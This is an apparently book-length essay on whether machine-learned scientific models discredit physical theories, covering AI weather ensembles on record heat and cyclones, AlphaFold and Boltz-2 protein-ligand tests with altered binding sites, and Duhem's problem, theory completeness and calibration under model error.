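With an ensemble, a forecaster does not have to choose between 38°C and 42°C. In the invented example, a good ensemble would have a fifth of its members at 42°C and the rest at 37°C every day, giving a 20% chance of a record. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not. The ensemble scores 0.16, the steady 38°C (which gives a record no chance) 0.20, the coin 0.50 and the daily 42°C 0.80. Exaggerating the probability can only worsen the expected Brier score.

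*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses scores of this kind to compare learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The study covers heat over land in 2022, forecast up to five days ahead, and again defines records relative to 1979–2017. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39–45% of the records that occurred were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for an operational version of GenCast. For London on 19 July 2022, every member of the physics-based ensemble forecast too low a temperature, even 12 hours ahead.

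The share of missed records also uses only the records that occurred, so an ensemble can improve it just by widening its spread. For example, Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, adjusting its average and spread at each place according to its errors in 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed only 9–16% of the records, about as few as WeatherNext 2. But it also predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred, while WeatherNext 2 predicted them at almost exactly the right frequency.

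Those false alarms worsen the Brier score. For records three days ahead, the correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%. GenCast's score was 21% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 24% better. A simple correction can therefore provide more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement. Many weather services already make such corrections, so the corrected ensemble is the fairer baseline, and the learned models still score better than it does.

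The size of the learned models' lead again depends on the reference data. The main results use the HRES analysis, but the results were mixed when the forecasts were scored against ERA5. Observations from 5,778 weather stations favored the learned models by a smaller margin. In the learned ensembles, 50–52% of station records were above every member's forecast, compared with 62–63% in the physics-based ensemble. The study covers only temperature in a single year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. Temperature varies smoothly from place to place, so success with record heat may not carry over to wind or rain.

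Van Velthoven and colleagues included cold and wind, and tested forecasts further beyond the old record. They measured a record's depth, the margin by which it beats the old one, in units of local variability. A heat record with a depth of 2 exceeds the old one by two standard deviations of that month's yearly maximum. They compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's for 2022, using a score that counts both missed records and false alarms. For forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles' heat scores were 18–34% better than ECMWF's at the edge of the old record and 55–62% better at a depth of 2.

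If learned models had a fixed cap, their advantage should shrink with depth. The heat result is weaker evidence against a cap than it looks, because only 28 cases, counted by grid point and time, reached a depth of 2, and most of the improvement came from giving low probabilities to deep records that did not occur. The physics-based ensemble predicted such records more than eight times too often, perhaps because its typical climate differs from that of ERA5, which the researchers used to define the records. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones.

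Cold records provide better evidence. In the 203 cases at a depth of 2, WeatherNext 2's error in the extreme range was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (0.38°C against 0.74°C). For wind, three of the four learned ensembles outperformed the physics-based ensemble at the edge of the old record, but in ten-day forecasts, two of those three no longer did so at a depth of 2. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, did worse throughout.

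The review by Messori and colleagues covers 73 journal papers on extreme weather and concludes that physics-based models still predict record-breaking weather better than learned models. But almost all the tests on records in those papers used learned models that produce a single forecast, the type most affected by the choice of score.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

A local record may not be unusual for a model trained on the whole world, since temperatures that would break the record in London are ordinary elsewhere. A stricter test of extrapolation is to remove a type of event from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet. They discarded every ERA5 state in which pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter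 of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. For a control version, they discarded the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

The control version and a version trained on all the data predicted the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. Forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980 hPa, whereas a Category 5 storm in ERA5 is below 970 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Its storm tracks were about as accurate as the full version's, and its scores for global weather were similar, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

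The forecaster's dilemma cannot explain this failure, because the versions had the same design, training method and test storms. The failure is much more direct evidence of a cap than the growing errors in the record tests, though it comes from one relatively early learned model.

FourCastNet could, however, generalize from one ocean to another. Sun and colleagues trained one version without strong western Pacific cyclones and another without strong North Atlantic cyclones. Each predicted that the test storms in the region where it had seen no strong cyclones would strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa. Both were less accurate overall than the full version, but the one trained without strong Pacific cyclones matched it on three of 13 storms.

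Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The training data still contained many of them with pressures below 988 hPa after the strong tropical cyclones were removed. But those storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones are driven by heat released as water vapour condenses, and their wind patterns differ. The model apparently needed examples of the same kind of storm, not just of low pressure.

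Real forecasts show a similar transfer between regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Messori and colleagues) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model predicted Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the largest amount in the training data for that region. The paper attributes the models' success to similar events elsewhere in the training data.

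Newer models may be less limited. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator that produced storms beyond the limits of its training data, from which its developers had withheld 96 records of extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey's. But they had set it to generate extreme storms, which is easier than predicting when a particular storm will become extreme. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones beat the physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than worldwide, but their storms were about as intense as those in ERA5, which are too weak.

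The FourCastNet experiment gives some reason to doubt that adding physical constraints, a common proposal, would improve extrapolation. The full version predicted Category 5 storms far better than the version trained without strong storms, even though neither reproduced the correct balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a cyclone. Sun and colleagues consider it more promising to use physics-based models to simulate storms stronger than any on record and add them to the training data. Researchers would still have to work out how to place these storms in a realistic global atmosphere without causing unphysical forecasts.

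## Protein structures and drug binding: correct answers and physical tests

Withholding strong cyclones from a weather model's training data showed how much the model depended on examples. Structural biologists can also test a model by changing the physical cause of an outcome and checking whether the prediction changes as it should. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments determine them. Physical simulation had managed this only for some small proteins. Newer models also predict where a drug attaches to a protein and how strongly. Some of them fail the test, still putting the drug in its usual place after researchers have filled that place with something else.

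### Simulating a protein as it folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred of them, that folds into a particular shape in water. In the standard physical account, it settles at or near the shape with the lowest free energy,

G = H − TS,

where H is roughly the energy of the protein and the water around it, T is the temperature, and S is the entropy, which is higher when the atoms can be arranged in more ways. Folding lowers H by bringing together parts of the chain that attract each other, but it also leaves the chain far fewer possible arrangements. The two effects nearly cancel. A folded protein is typically only 5–15 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded chain, so a small error in the calculation can favour the wrong shape.

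Quantum calculations for so many atoms would take far too long. Researchers use a force field instead, which is an approximate formula for the energy. For two atoms that are not bonded to each other, a typical force field has

E = A/r¹² − B/r⁶ + Cq₁q₂/r,

where r is the distance between the atoms and q₁ and q₂ are their charges. The first term stops atoms from overlapping, the second is a weak attraction and the third is the electric force. Other terms treat chemical bonds much like springs. Researchers fit many of the constants to quantum calculations and measurements. A simulation works out the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ s) and repeats. For a protein that folds in a millisecond, that means 500 billion steps.

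*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists three obstacles: the computing time, the dependence of a protein's stability on its surroundings, and force fields that are not accurate enough.

### What AlphaFold uses instead

Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein. Biologists line up the amino acid sequences of these versions in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein and have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 20, the protein may work badly until a second mutation reverses the charge at position 85. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which is evidence that they touch. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers turned to such statistical methods around 2010,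 when it had become clear that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy with existing computers.

AlphaFold 2 takes in the protein's sequence, its alignment with related sequences, and any known structures of related proteins. One part of the network keeps a table of the relations between every pair of amino acids. It updates these relations in groups of three, because the distances between three points must form a triangle. Another part turns the table into positions in space. The developers trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, and on confident predictions from an earlier training round. AlphaFold 2 uses a force field only at the end, to correct details such as overlapping atoms. Jumper and colleagues found that this step does not make the structure more accurate.

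The main test was CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. In CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The error is measured as root mean square deviation (RMSD), a kind of average distance between matching atoms after the two structures are superimposed. The calculation here leaves out the worst 5% of the chain. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the contest, called many of the predictions "essentially indistinguishable" from experimental structures. AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 Å on 3,144 later structures without a close relative in the training data.

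Other leading teams at CASP14 also used evolutionary data, so the contest did not test data against pure physics. Its results are also consistent with proteins settling near their lowest free energy. Simulations fall short because they take too long, their force fields are too rough, and they don't use the evolutionary evidence that AlphaFold relies on. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when that evidence is scarce, with fewer than about 30 sequences in the alignment.

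AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from a single prediction, but these are steps in the network's computation rather than stages of folding. The network starts with every amino acid at the same point and often breaks the chain while arranging them, which a real protein cannot do.

AlphaFold is also weak at predicting the effects of mutations. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, tested AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, on 6,967 mutant proteins, each with one changed amino acid. Most of the mutations hardly altered the protein's shape. The correlation between the predicted and measured change in shape at the mutated position was about 0.55 overall, but only about 0.2 for the mutations with the largest effects.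 Looking only at large changes can itself lower a correlation, but the measured change in shape also correlated at about 0.6 with the measured change in how much of the protein's surface is exposed to water, and that correlation did not fall for large changes. The surface measure cannot replace AlphaFold, because calculating it requires the mutant's structure.

### Free energy perturbation

Drug designers want to know where a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein and how tightly it binds. Its position and orientation are called its pose. The strength of binding is often given as K_d, the concentration of free ligand at which half of the protein molecules have a ligand attached. The free energy of binding is

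ΔG = RT ln K_d,

with K_d in moles per litre and RT about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. A K_d of one millionth of a mole per litre gives −8.2 kcal/mol. Every further 1.36 kcal/mol makes the binding ten times as tight.

Docking programs try many poses and score each with a quick, rough formula. Free energy perturbation (FEP) is far slower but usually more accurate. In its most common form, it calculates how much more tightly ligand B binds than a similar ligand A:

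1. Researchers set up two simulations, one of A in the protein's pocket, usually starting from an experimental structure, and one of A alone in water.
2. In both, they turn A into B through a series of artificial stages. A hydrogen atom might gradually fade out while a chlorine atom fades in.
3. At each stage, they take many snapshots of the moving atoms and calculate the energy change ΔE that switching to the next stage would cause in each. Robert Zwanzig's formula of 1954 converts these into a free energy change, ΔG = −RT ln⟨e^(−ΔE/RT)⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over the snapshots.
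4. They add up the stages and subtract the total in water from the total in the protein.

If ΔE is 0 in half of the snapshots and 2 kcal/mol in the other half, the formula gives about 0.4 kcal/mol. This is lower than the ordinary average of 1 because the formula gives more weight to snapshots with low ΔE, which already suit the next stage. Such snapshots would almost never occur if the stages were too far apart, so the change has to be gradual.

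The stages can be chemically impossible because a free energy difference depends only on the start and end states. If turning A into B raises the free energy by 1.6 kcal/mol in the pocket and 3.0 in water, B binds more strongly than A by 1.4 kcal/mol, or about tenfold. The answer can still be wrong if the force field is inaccurate, the simulation is too short or the starting pose is incorrect.

### Boltz-2 and its claimed accuracy

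AlphaFold 3 and similar networks are called co-folding models because they predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. Boltz-2, an open model from a team centred on MIT and the company Recursion, also predicts how strongly the ligand binds. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025, *Boltz-2*) trained a separate module for this on about 1.2 million measured binding strengths from public databases and on further data that record only whether a compound binds.

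Boltz-2's predictions for four proteins had an average correlation of 0.66 with experimental measurements. Passaro and colleagues say this approaches the accuracy of FEP at more than 1,000 times the speed. Boltz-2 also did better than every entry in the binding part of CASP16, although the team ran it after the contest. On eight private data sets from Recursion, its correlation was above 0.55 for three, but its performance was limited on the other five. The team notes FEP's accuracy also varies between proteins.

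The four-protein test was easier than it sounds because all four proteins are kinases, a large family of enzymes that have similar pockets and that drug companies have studied heavily. Passaro and colleagues removed proteins from the binding data if their sequences were at least 90% identical to a test protein's, but many less similar kinases would have stayed in the training data.

*STORM* (2026) describes a model that does not use three-dimensional structures or work out where the ligand sits, yet has correlations comparable to Boltz-2's on three benchmarks, including the four-protein test and CASP16. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the forces between a protein and its ligand.

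### Independent tests of Boltz-2

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions with 489 usable, unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and another co-folding model, Chai-1, placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of the experimental pose. Boltz-2 placed 53% that closely, and a docking program 40%. Boltz-2's binding predictions correlated most strongly with measured potency among the methods tested.

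In this test, AlphaFold 3 did as well on unfamiliar ligands as on familiar ones. The pocket was familiar, though, because up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cut-offs. In all 20 cases where a loop of the protein had moved by about 8 Å to an open position, AlphaFold 3 missed the movement. It can evidently find the right pose without predicting how the protein changes shape to fit the ligand.

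Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, judged Boltz-2 much less favourably. They compared it with ESMACS, a physics-based method that averages many simulations of each complex, on 38,482 compounds for two proteins. The two methods' predictions showed weak to moderate agreement overall, but no significant correlation among the 100 compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein. They conclude that Boltz-2 cannot reliably identify promising drug candidates.

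This comparison alone does not justify such a strong conclusion. ESMACS energies are calculated, not measured, and a generative program had designed many of the compounds to score well on ESMACS. The top 100 compounds also inevitably had similar Boltz-2 scores, which lowers any correlation. *ToolMol* (2026) compared Boltz-2 with a version of FEP on only 32 compounds, but these included both binders and non-binders of one protein. Boltz-2 scores had a correlation of about 0.65 with the FEP results, compared with 0.3 for docking.

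The timings reported by Wan and colleagues do support the claim about speed. Boltz-2 took about 75 seconds per compound on one graphics chip, while the most detailed ESMACS calculations took up to 47 chip-hours per complex, more than 2,000 times as long. However, the ESMACS calculations ran on a different kind of chip, and ESMACS is a different method from FEP.

Boltz-2 is better at ranking compounds by potency than at predicting how much their potencies differ. Suenaga and Okimoto (2026), in *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns*, found that its predictions for 57 kinase-drug pairs had a correlation of about 0.82 with measured potency, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that used each drug's average potency. But the predictions understated the differences, with a one-unit difference in measured potency (on a logarithmic scale) corresponding to a predicted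 difference of about 0.58 units. Suenaga and Okimoto could not rule out that Boltz-2's training data included some of these measurements.

### Impossible geometry and familiar pockets

A predicted pose can be within 2 Å of the correct one and still be physically impossible. PoseBusters, which Martin Buttenschoen and colleagues published in 2024, tests for this. One test requires atoms of the protein and ligand to be farther apart than 75% of the sum of their radii, or about 2.4 Å for a carbon and an oxygen. Another checks that the ligand has not turned into its mirror image, which can be a different drug.

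PoseBusters also includes a set of test complexes. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of the ligands in this set within 2 Å of their experimental positions, and over 93% when given the binding pocket. The docking program AutoDock Vina, also given the pocket, placed about 60% that accurately.

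Runs N' Poses is a harder test, with 2,600 complexes released after the training cut-off of the co-folding models AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) scores each complex by its similarity to the closest training example. The score is the overlap of the two pockets multiplied by the overlap of the two ligand poses, so a 90% pocket overlap and a 50% pose overlap give a similarity of 45 out of 100.

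All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. They usually still found the right pocket, so the main difficulty was predicting an unfamiliar pose inside it. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorize poses. Unfamiliar complexes may also be harder in other ways, but the results for Boltz-2 support their conclusion. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more Protein Data Bank entries than Boltz-1, which made more of the test complexes familiar but did not seem to improve accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

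Across the four models, 23% of the predictions failed the PoseBusters distance check and 16% failed the mirror-image check. The Boltz developers largely fixed such errors in Boltz-1x, which uses simple physical formulas to push atoms apart and correct their arrangement while the model generates a structure. They later added the same method to Boltz-2. In the tests by Škrinjar and colleagues, Boltz-1x produced far fewer impossible structures than Boltz-1, but it placed no more ligands correctly and depended just as much on familiar examples. Passing geometric checks therefore does not show that a model can predict where a ligand binds.

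### Changing the binding site

Masters and colleagues tested four co-folding models by altering the interactions that hold a ligand in its protein. One protein was CDK2, which binds ATP, the cell's energy-carrying molecule. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in the pocket. They made three kinds of changes to the 11 amino acids that touch ATP: removing their side chains, replacing the amino acids with bulky, greasy ones that fill the pocket, or replacing them with ones of very different size and polarity. They also altered the ligands. They replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, and they added methyl groups to glucose, which binds a different protein, to block the hydrogen bonds that hold it there.

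To check their expectations, they ran physical simulations of how often each ligand would stay bound.

| System | Chance of being bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unchanged | 0.61 | all place ATP correctly or nearly so |
| Pocket side chains removed | 0.42 | all keep ATP in place |
| Pocket filled with bulky side chains | 0.00 | two keep ATP inside, two shift it |
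| Side chains replaced with dissimilar ones | 0.00 | all keep ATP in the pocket |
| ATP with a charge of +3 | 0.00 | two barely move it, two shift it partly |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 0.81 | three keep it in place, one expels it |

Removing the side chains is a weak test, since ATP was still bound 42% of the time in the simulation. Filling the pocket and substituting dissimilar side chains provide much stronger evidence, because ATP was never bound in those simulations. Some of the predicted structures even had ATP atoms overlapping with protein atoms. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with placing glucose outside the pocket as soon as one methyl group was added, but their own simulation indicates that the glucose should usually have stayed.

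Masters and colleagues found the same problem in AlphaFold 3 when they repeated the three changes to the pocket on 285 complexes. Among complexes with a high confidence score, the model placed the ligand correctly in 78% before the changes and still put it in the same place in 42–52% afterwards. Three of the four models also made the same kind of error on a MEK1 complex that was not in their training data.

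This evidence has two limits. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, and a protein with 11 changes might not fold properly. The models were also trained on complexes that had formed, and they must always place the ligand somewhere. But they could have placed it elsewhere on the surface, and their confidence scores did not reliably flag the failures.

The likely cause is the alignment. Changing a few amino acids barely affects which related proteins a database search finds, so the model receives almost the same evolutionary evidence and makes almost the same prediction. This shortcut works for natural proteins because those with similar sequences usually have similar pockets and bind similar molecules. An ordinary held-out test therefore cannot show whether a model's predictions depend on the physical forces or on the protein's family, but a test that changes only the pocket can.

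The same kind of test gives mixed results for Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength. Bret and colleagues found that it was very good at separating real ligands from false ones in the results of large docking searches. But its predictions did not respond to key mutations in the binding site, or in some cases even to replacing the protein with a different one. The predicted strength also depended little on the accuracy of the pose, whereas the energy in a physical calculation depends directly on the positions of the atoms.

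Suenaga and Okimoto, on the other hand, found that Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects of real mutations that make cancer drugs fail. One mutation in the kinase ABL1 weakens the drug dasatinib about 2,100-fold. Boltz-2 correctly predicted a weakening, but of only about 63-fold. Databases used to train Boltz-2 contain many measurements of these well-known mutations, so the model may have learned their effects from examples. *BoltzOmics* reports that across four other proteins, Boltz-2's correlation with experiment was about 0.75 for the normal versions and 0.48–0.60 for mutants, better than docking on both.

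*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes an error in Boltz-2's training data that the model's predictions did not repeat. A researcher named Chen takes this as evidence that Boltz-2 has learned some physics, but a model fitted to many correct measurements can avoid repeating a wrong one without representing any forces. Chen also found that Boltz-2 does poorly when water molecules are buried in the binding site. Passaro and colleagues had listed water among the things its binding module does not explicitly handle.

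Newer models may depend less on familiar examples. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company spun off from DeepMind, says its IsoDDE system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses. The company also says IsoDDE can predict binding strength more accurately than FEP, without needing an experimental structure, and correctly predicted some pockets that open only when a ligand binds. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi calls the system a major advance but adds that "we know nothing of the details". Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential and expects open models to catch up using public data. The company's announcement reports no tests with altered binding sites, so IsoDDE could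 be much better at unfamiliar complexes and still fail when a change to the binding site changes the forces on the ligand.

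## What a theory's defeat shows about the theory

When a learned model beats a theory derived from physical principles, it is tempting to conclude that the theory has been discredited. The reasoning has three steps:

1. A theory deserves trust in proportion to how well its predictions fit experiments.
2. A learned model now fits the experiments better than the theory does.
3. Scientists should therefore move their trust from the theory to the learned model.

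The claim that the learned model fits better is well supported for river flow, hurricane tracks up to three days ahead and protein shapes. It needs qualifying in the other cases. An unfitted formula did as well as the aftershock network, and the crystal network's advantage depended on the database. For density functionals and record-breaking weather, which did better depended on what researchers measured.

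| Case | What lost | Main reason it lost | What the winner took from physics | Where its advantage ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershocks | Coulomb stress maps | The sign of the stress change on assumed faults is a poor guide | Stresses from elastic theory | Simple stress formulas do as well |
| Crystal energies | DFT with standard functionals | Approximate functional, poor reference energies | Hundreds of thousands of DFT results | Choosing between competing compounds |
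| Density functionals | Functionals built from exact conditions | Their formulas are too simple | The DFT framework, accurate calculated energies, some exact conditions | Electron densities, for some fitted functionals |
| River flow | Models calibrated to one basin at a time | Rigid structure, and no information from other basins | Very little, except in versions that conserve water | A warmer climate |
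| Hurricane tracks | Global physics-based models | Probably fitted cloud formulas and fast-growing small errors | Reanalysis for training, starting states | About five days ahead in the Atlantic |
| Record-breaking weather | ECMWF's forecasts, on some scores | False alarms, and too little spread in the ensemble | The same as for hurricanes | Kinds of storm missing from the training data |
| Proteins and drugs | Simulation with force fields | Computing time, approximate forces | Some geometric rules | Altered binding sites, unfamiliar poses |

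A good fit is also not enough to justify trusting a model. The straight line fitted to two pendulum swings was thirty times as accurate as the textbook formula, but nobody should trust it to predict a pendulum's swing on the Moon. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones had normal scores for global weather but could not predict a Category 5 storm. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, point out that physicists expect much more from a theory than fit. They expect it to account for data in several fields and to connect with principles that are already well confirmed. General relativity explained only a small amount of new data, but it won acceptance quickly because it also resolved contradictions in the older theory of gravity.

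### The law and the approximation

The argument also treats "the theory" as one thing. The calculations that were less accurate than the crystal network are based on quantum mechanics, but they also use an approximate functional, adjusted reference energies and a crystal at absolute zero, none of which quantum mechanics requires.

Researchers can test whether the law or the approximation is at fault by keeping the law and improving the approximation. When Reents and colleagues switched to imitations of a better functional, more than half of the error disappeared before they fitted anything to measurements, so the approximation was responsible for at least that much. For very small systems, where chemists can solve the quantum equations almost exactly, the calculations agreed closely with measured ionization energies. If quantum mechanics were at fault, solving its equations more accurately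 should not help this much.

Pangu-Weather's success does not refute the equations of fluid motion either. The model contains no equations of motion, yet in its output a wind in the northern hemisphere turned to the right, as those equations require. AlphaFold's success is likewise compatible with proteins settling near their lowest free energy.

For aftershocks and rivers, the evidence counts against specific hypotheses within the physical theories. One hypothesis is that aftershocks are rare where Coulomb stress falls. The other is that a handful of connected water stores, adjusted to one river's record, can describe a basin. The evidence does not count against elastic theory or the conservation of water, and no case counts against a fundamental law.

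### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. A prediction O follows only from a hypothesis H together with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ:

(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If the measurement disagrees with the prediction O, then H or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false, but logic alone is not enough to determine which. In a Coulomb map, H is the hypothesis that lasting changes in stress set off aftershocks. The auxiliary assumptions include the slip model, a uniform elastic crust, the directions of the buried faults and a friction coefficient of 0.4.

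Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this problem twice. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravitation, they kept the law, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and they proposed another unknown planet, but it did not exist. The law was wrong, and general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915. A better-fitting curve for either orbit would have helped astronomers predict the planet's position, but it would not have helped them decide which assumption to drop.

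If a learned model predicts better than a theory from the same inputs, random noise in the measurements cannot fully explain the theory's error. To narrow the causes further, researchers have to change the theory's assumptions one at a time, as Hardebeck and Harris did for aftershocks in stress shadows.

Training the learned model on examples from the theory is also risky. Hogg and Villar warn that models trained to imitate simulations amplify confirmation bias. Before fine-tuning, for example, the crystal network agreed closely with DFT because it had learned from DFT, so the agreement was no evidence that either was right.

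### How much is left to predict?

A theory can have a large error because it is poor or because the outcome is inherently hard to predict. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate the two with a ratio that they call completeness:

completeness = (e_naive − e_theory) / (e_naive − e_best).

Here e_naive is the error of a simple baseline, e_theory is the error of the theory with its best-fitting parameters, and e_best is the smallest error that any method could achieve from the same inputs.

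Suppose the baseline has an error of 10 and the theory has an error of 4. If the best achievable error is 3.5, the theory's completeness is 6/6.5, or 92%. Reducing the error much further would require measuring something new. If the best achievable error is 1, completeness is 6/9, or 67%, and a better theory using the same inputs could remove three quarters of the remaining error.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate e_best by table lookup, which means collecting many observations for each exact combination of inputs and predicting their average. No model can remove the scatter that remains using only those inputs. They applied the method to human behaviour, where experimenters can put the same question to many people. A leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, although its mean squared error of 67.38 looks large. The best model of how people try to produce random sequences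 was only 24% complete.

The same conditions rarely recur in most natural sciences, so a learned model has to stand in for the table. A better model might be found later, so the learned model's error gives only an upper limit on the theory's completeness. The calculation is easy for river flow because the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency is already a completeness score, with the average flow as the baseline and a best error of zero. Dividing the median for SAC-SMA by the median for the LSTM gives a rough upper limit of 84% with Daymet rainfall (0.65/0.77) and 91% with NLDAS (0.67/0.74). The conventional model therefore captured most of what the network could predict, though average flow is an easy baseline to beat.

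Completeness also depends on which experiments researchers choose. For three 60° swings of pendulums 0.25, 1 and 4 m long, the textbook formula for the period has a mean absolute error of 0.171 s, compared with 1.196 s for always predicting the average period. If a perfect prediction is possible, the formula is 86% complete. But for swings of a 1 m pendulum at 55°, 60° and 65°, the formula's error is 0.148 s and a constant prediction's is 0.019 s, so the formula's completeness is about −680%. The formula describes the effect of length very well but leaves out the effect of amplitude, so its score depends on which of the two the experiments vary.

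A high score also means less for a model that could have fitted almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits made-up data. A neural network could fit invented timings in which longer pendulums swing faster, but the formula could not, so real timings are a harder test for the formula. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between the two measures, with learned models usually scoring high on completeness because they are flexible.

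The original measure also scores a theory by its single best parameter setting. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends the measure to the whole range of predictions a theory allows, so a theory with many settings that fit badly gets a lower score. This matters for a model such as SAC-SMA, which is accurate only after researchers search thousands of parameter combinations for each river.

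### A wrong theory and a confident wrong answer

Completeness measures the size of a theory's error but not its effect on the theory's constants. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to include structural error when fitting a model to data. They wrote each measurement z as

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where η is the theory's prediction for conditions x with parameters θ, δ is the structural error and ε is noise. Ordinary fitting leaves out δ, which amounts to assuming that the theory is perfect once its parameters are right. Kennedy and O'Hagan tried their method on data from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk in Russia.

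Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan later devised a much simpler example. A machine turns effort x into work. In theory the work is θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency. In reality friction takes a growing share, and the work is

0.65x / (1 + x/20).

The true efficiency is 0.65, the slope at very low effort, where friction hardly matters. Suppose an experimenter measures the work at various efforts and fits the straight line θx. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the resulting estimates of θ, each followed by its calculated uncertainty (one standard deviation).

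| Number of measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With efforts from 0.1 to 4, the estimate from 11 measurements is about three standard deviations from the truth. With 91 measurements, the estimate is more than six standard deviations away, because it has barely moved while its stated uncertainty has shrunk. At low efforts, 31 measurements happen to give almost the right answer, and more data moves the estimate away from it. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) finds the same with a variant of the machine and concludes that no number of measurements can make up for a wrong model.

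This happens because no single slope matches the data at every x. A noise-free measurement at x = 1 implies an efficiency of 0.619, and one at x = 6 implies 0.5. The fitted value is a compromise that depends on where the experimenter measured.

A wrong efficiency can even give better predictions than the true one. At x = 6 the machine produces 3.0 units of work. The line with the true efficiency predicts 3.9, and the line with an efficiency of 0.565 predicts 3.39. A tuned theory that predicts well may therefore have the wrong constants, and a learned model's better predictions are very little evidence about whether those constants are right.

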